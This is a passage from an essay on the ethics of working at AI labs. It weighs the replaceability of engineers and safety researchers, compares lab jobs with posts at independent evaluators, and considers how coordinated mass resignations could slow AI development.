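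Replaceability matters more to how much good or harm a person does, and it applies to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer would speed up a lab's progress by 1% and her replacement would speed it up by 0.9%. By taking the job, she adds only 0.1 percentage points. Similarly, if a safety researcher would remove 10 units of risk and her replacement would remove 9, she removes only one extra unit by taking the job. People who work at labs can be tempted to treat their harmful contributions as replaceable and their helpful ones as unique.

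The safety researcher must also compare her other options. If she could remove four units at an independent evaluator that would otherwise leave the post empty, she should go there, even though her work at the lab looks more impressive. Carlsmith has a similar worry, that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. But if her replacement at the lab would come from that same evaluator, the two might only exchange jobs.

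Replacement is rarely perfect. A lab that loses an engineer may take months to fill the post or may hire someone worse, and a few researchers are very hard to replace. If Alec Radford had not built the first GPT model, someone else would probably have built something like it, but perhaps not for years. The replacement argument is therefore weakest for the most talented engineers, whom the labs most want to hire. For safety staff, the argument depends on who would take the job instead. George's older colleague knew who would take the job if George refused it, but an applicant to a lab usually has to guess, and may imagine someone reckless because the comparison flatters her.

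The number of people who leave also matters. Each of the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* might correctly believe that a lab could replace her, but no lab could quickly replace a large share of them. If only the safety staff left, the labs might keep building with less care, as Benton's former colleagues fear. If many capabilities engineers left with them, building would slow down. Employees could reduce the risk of leaving alone by agreeing to resign only when enough others had promised to, or when their company crossed a line they had set in advance.
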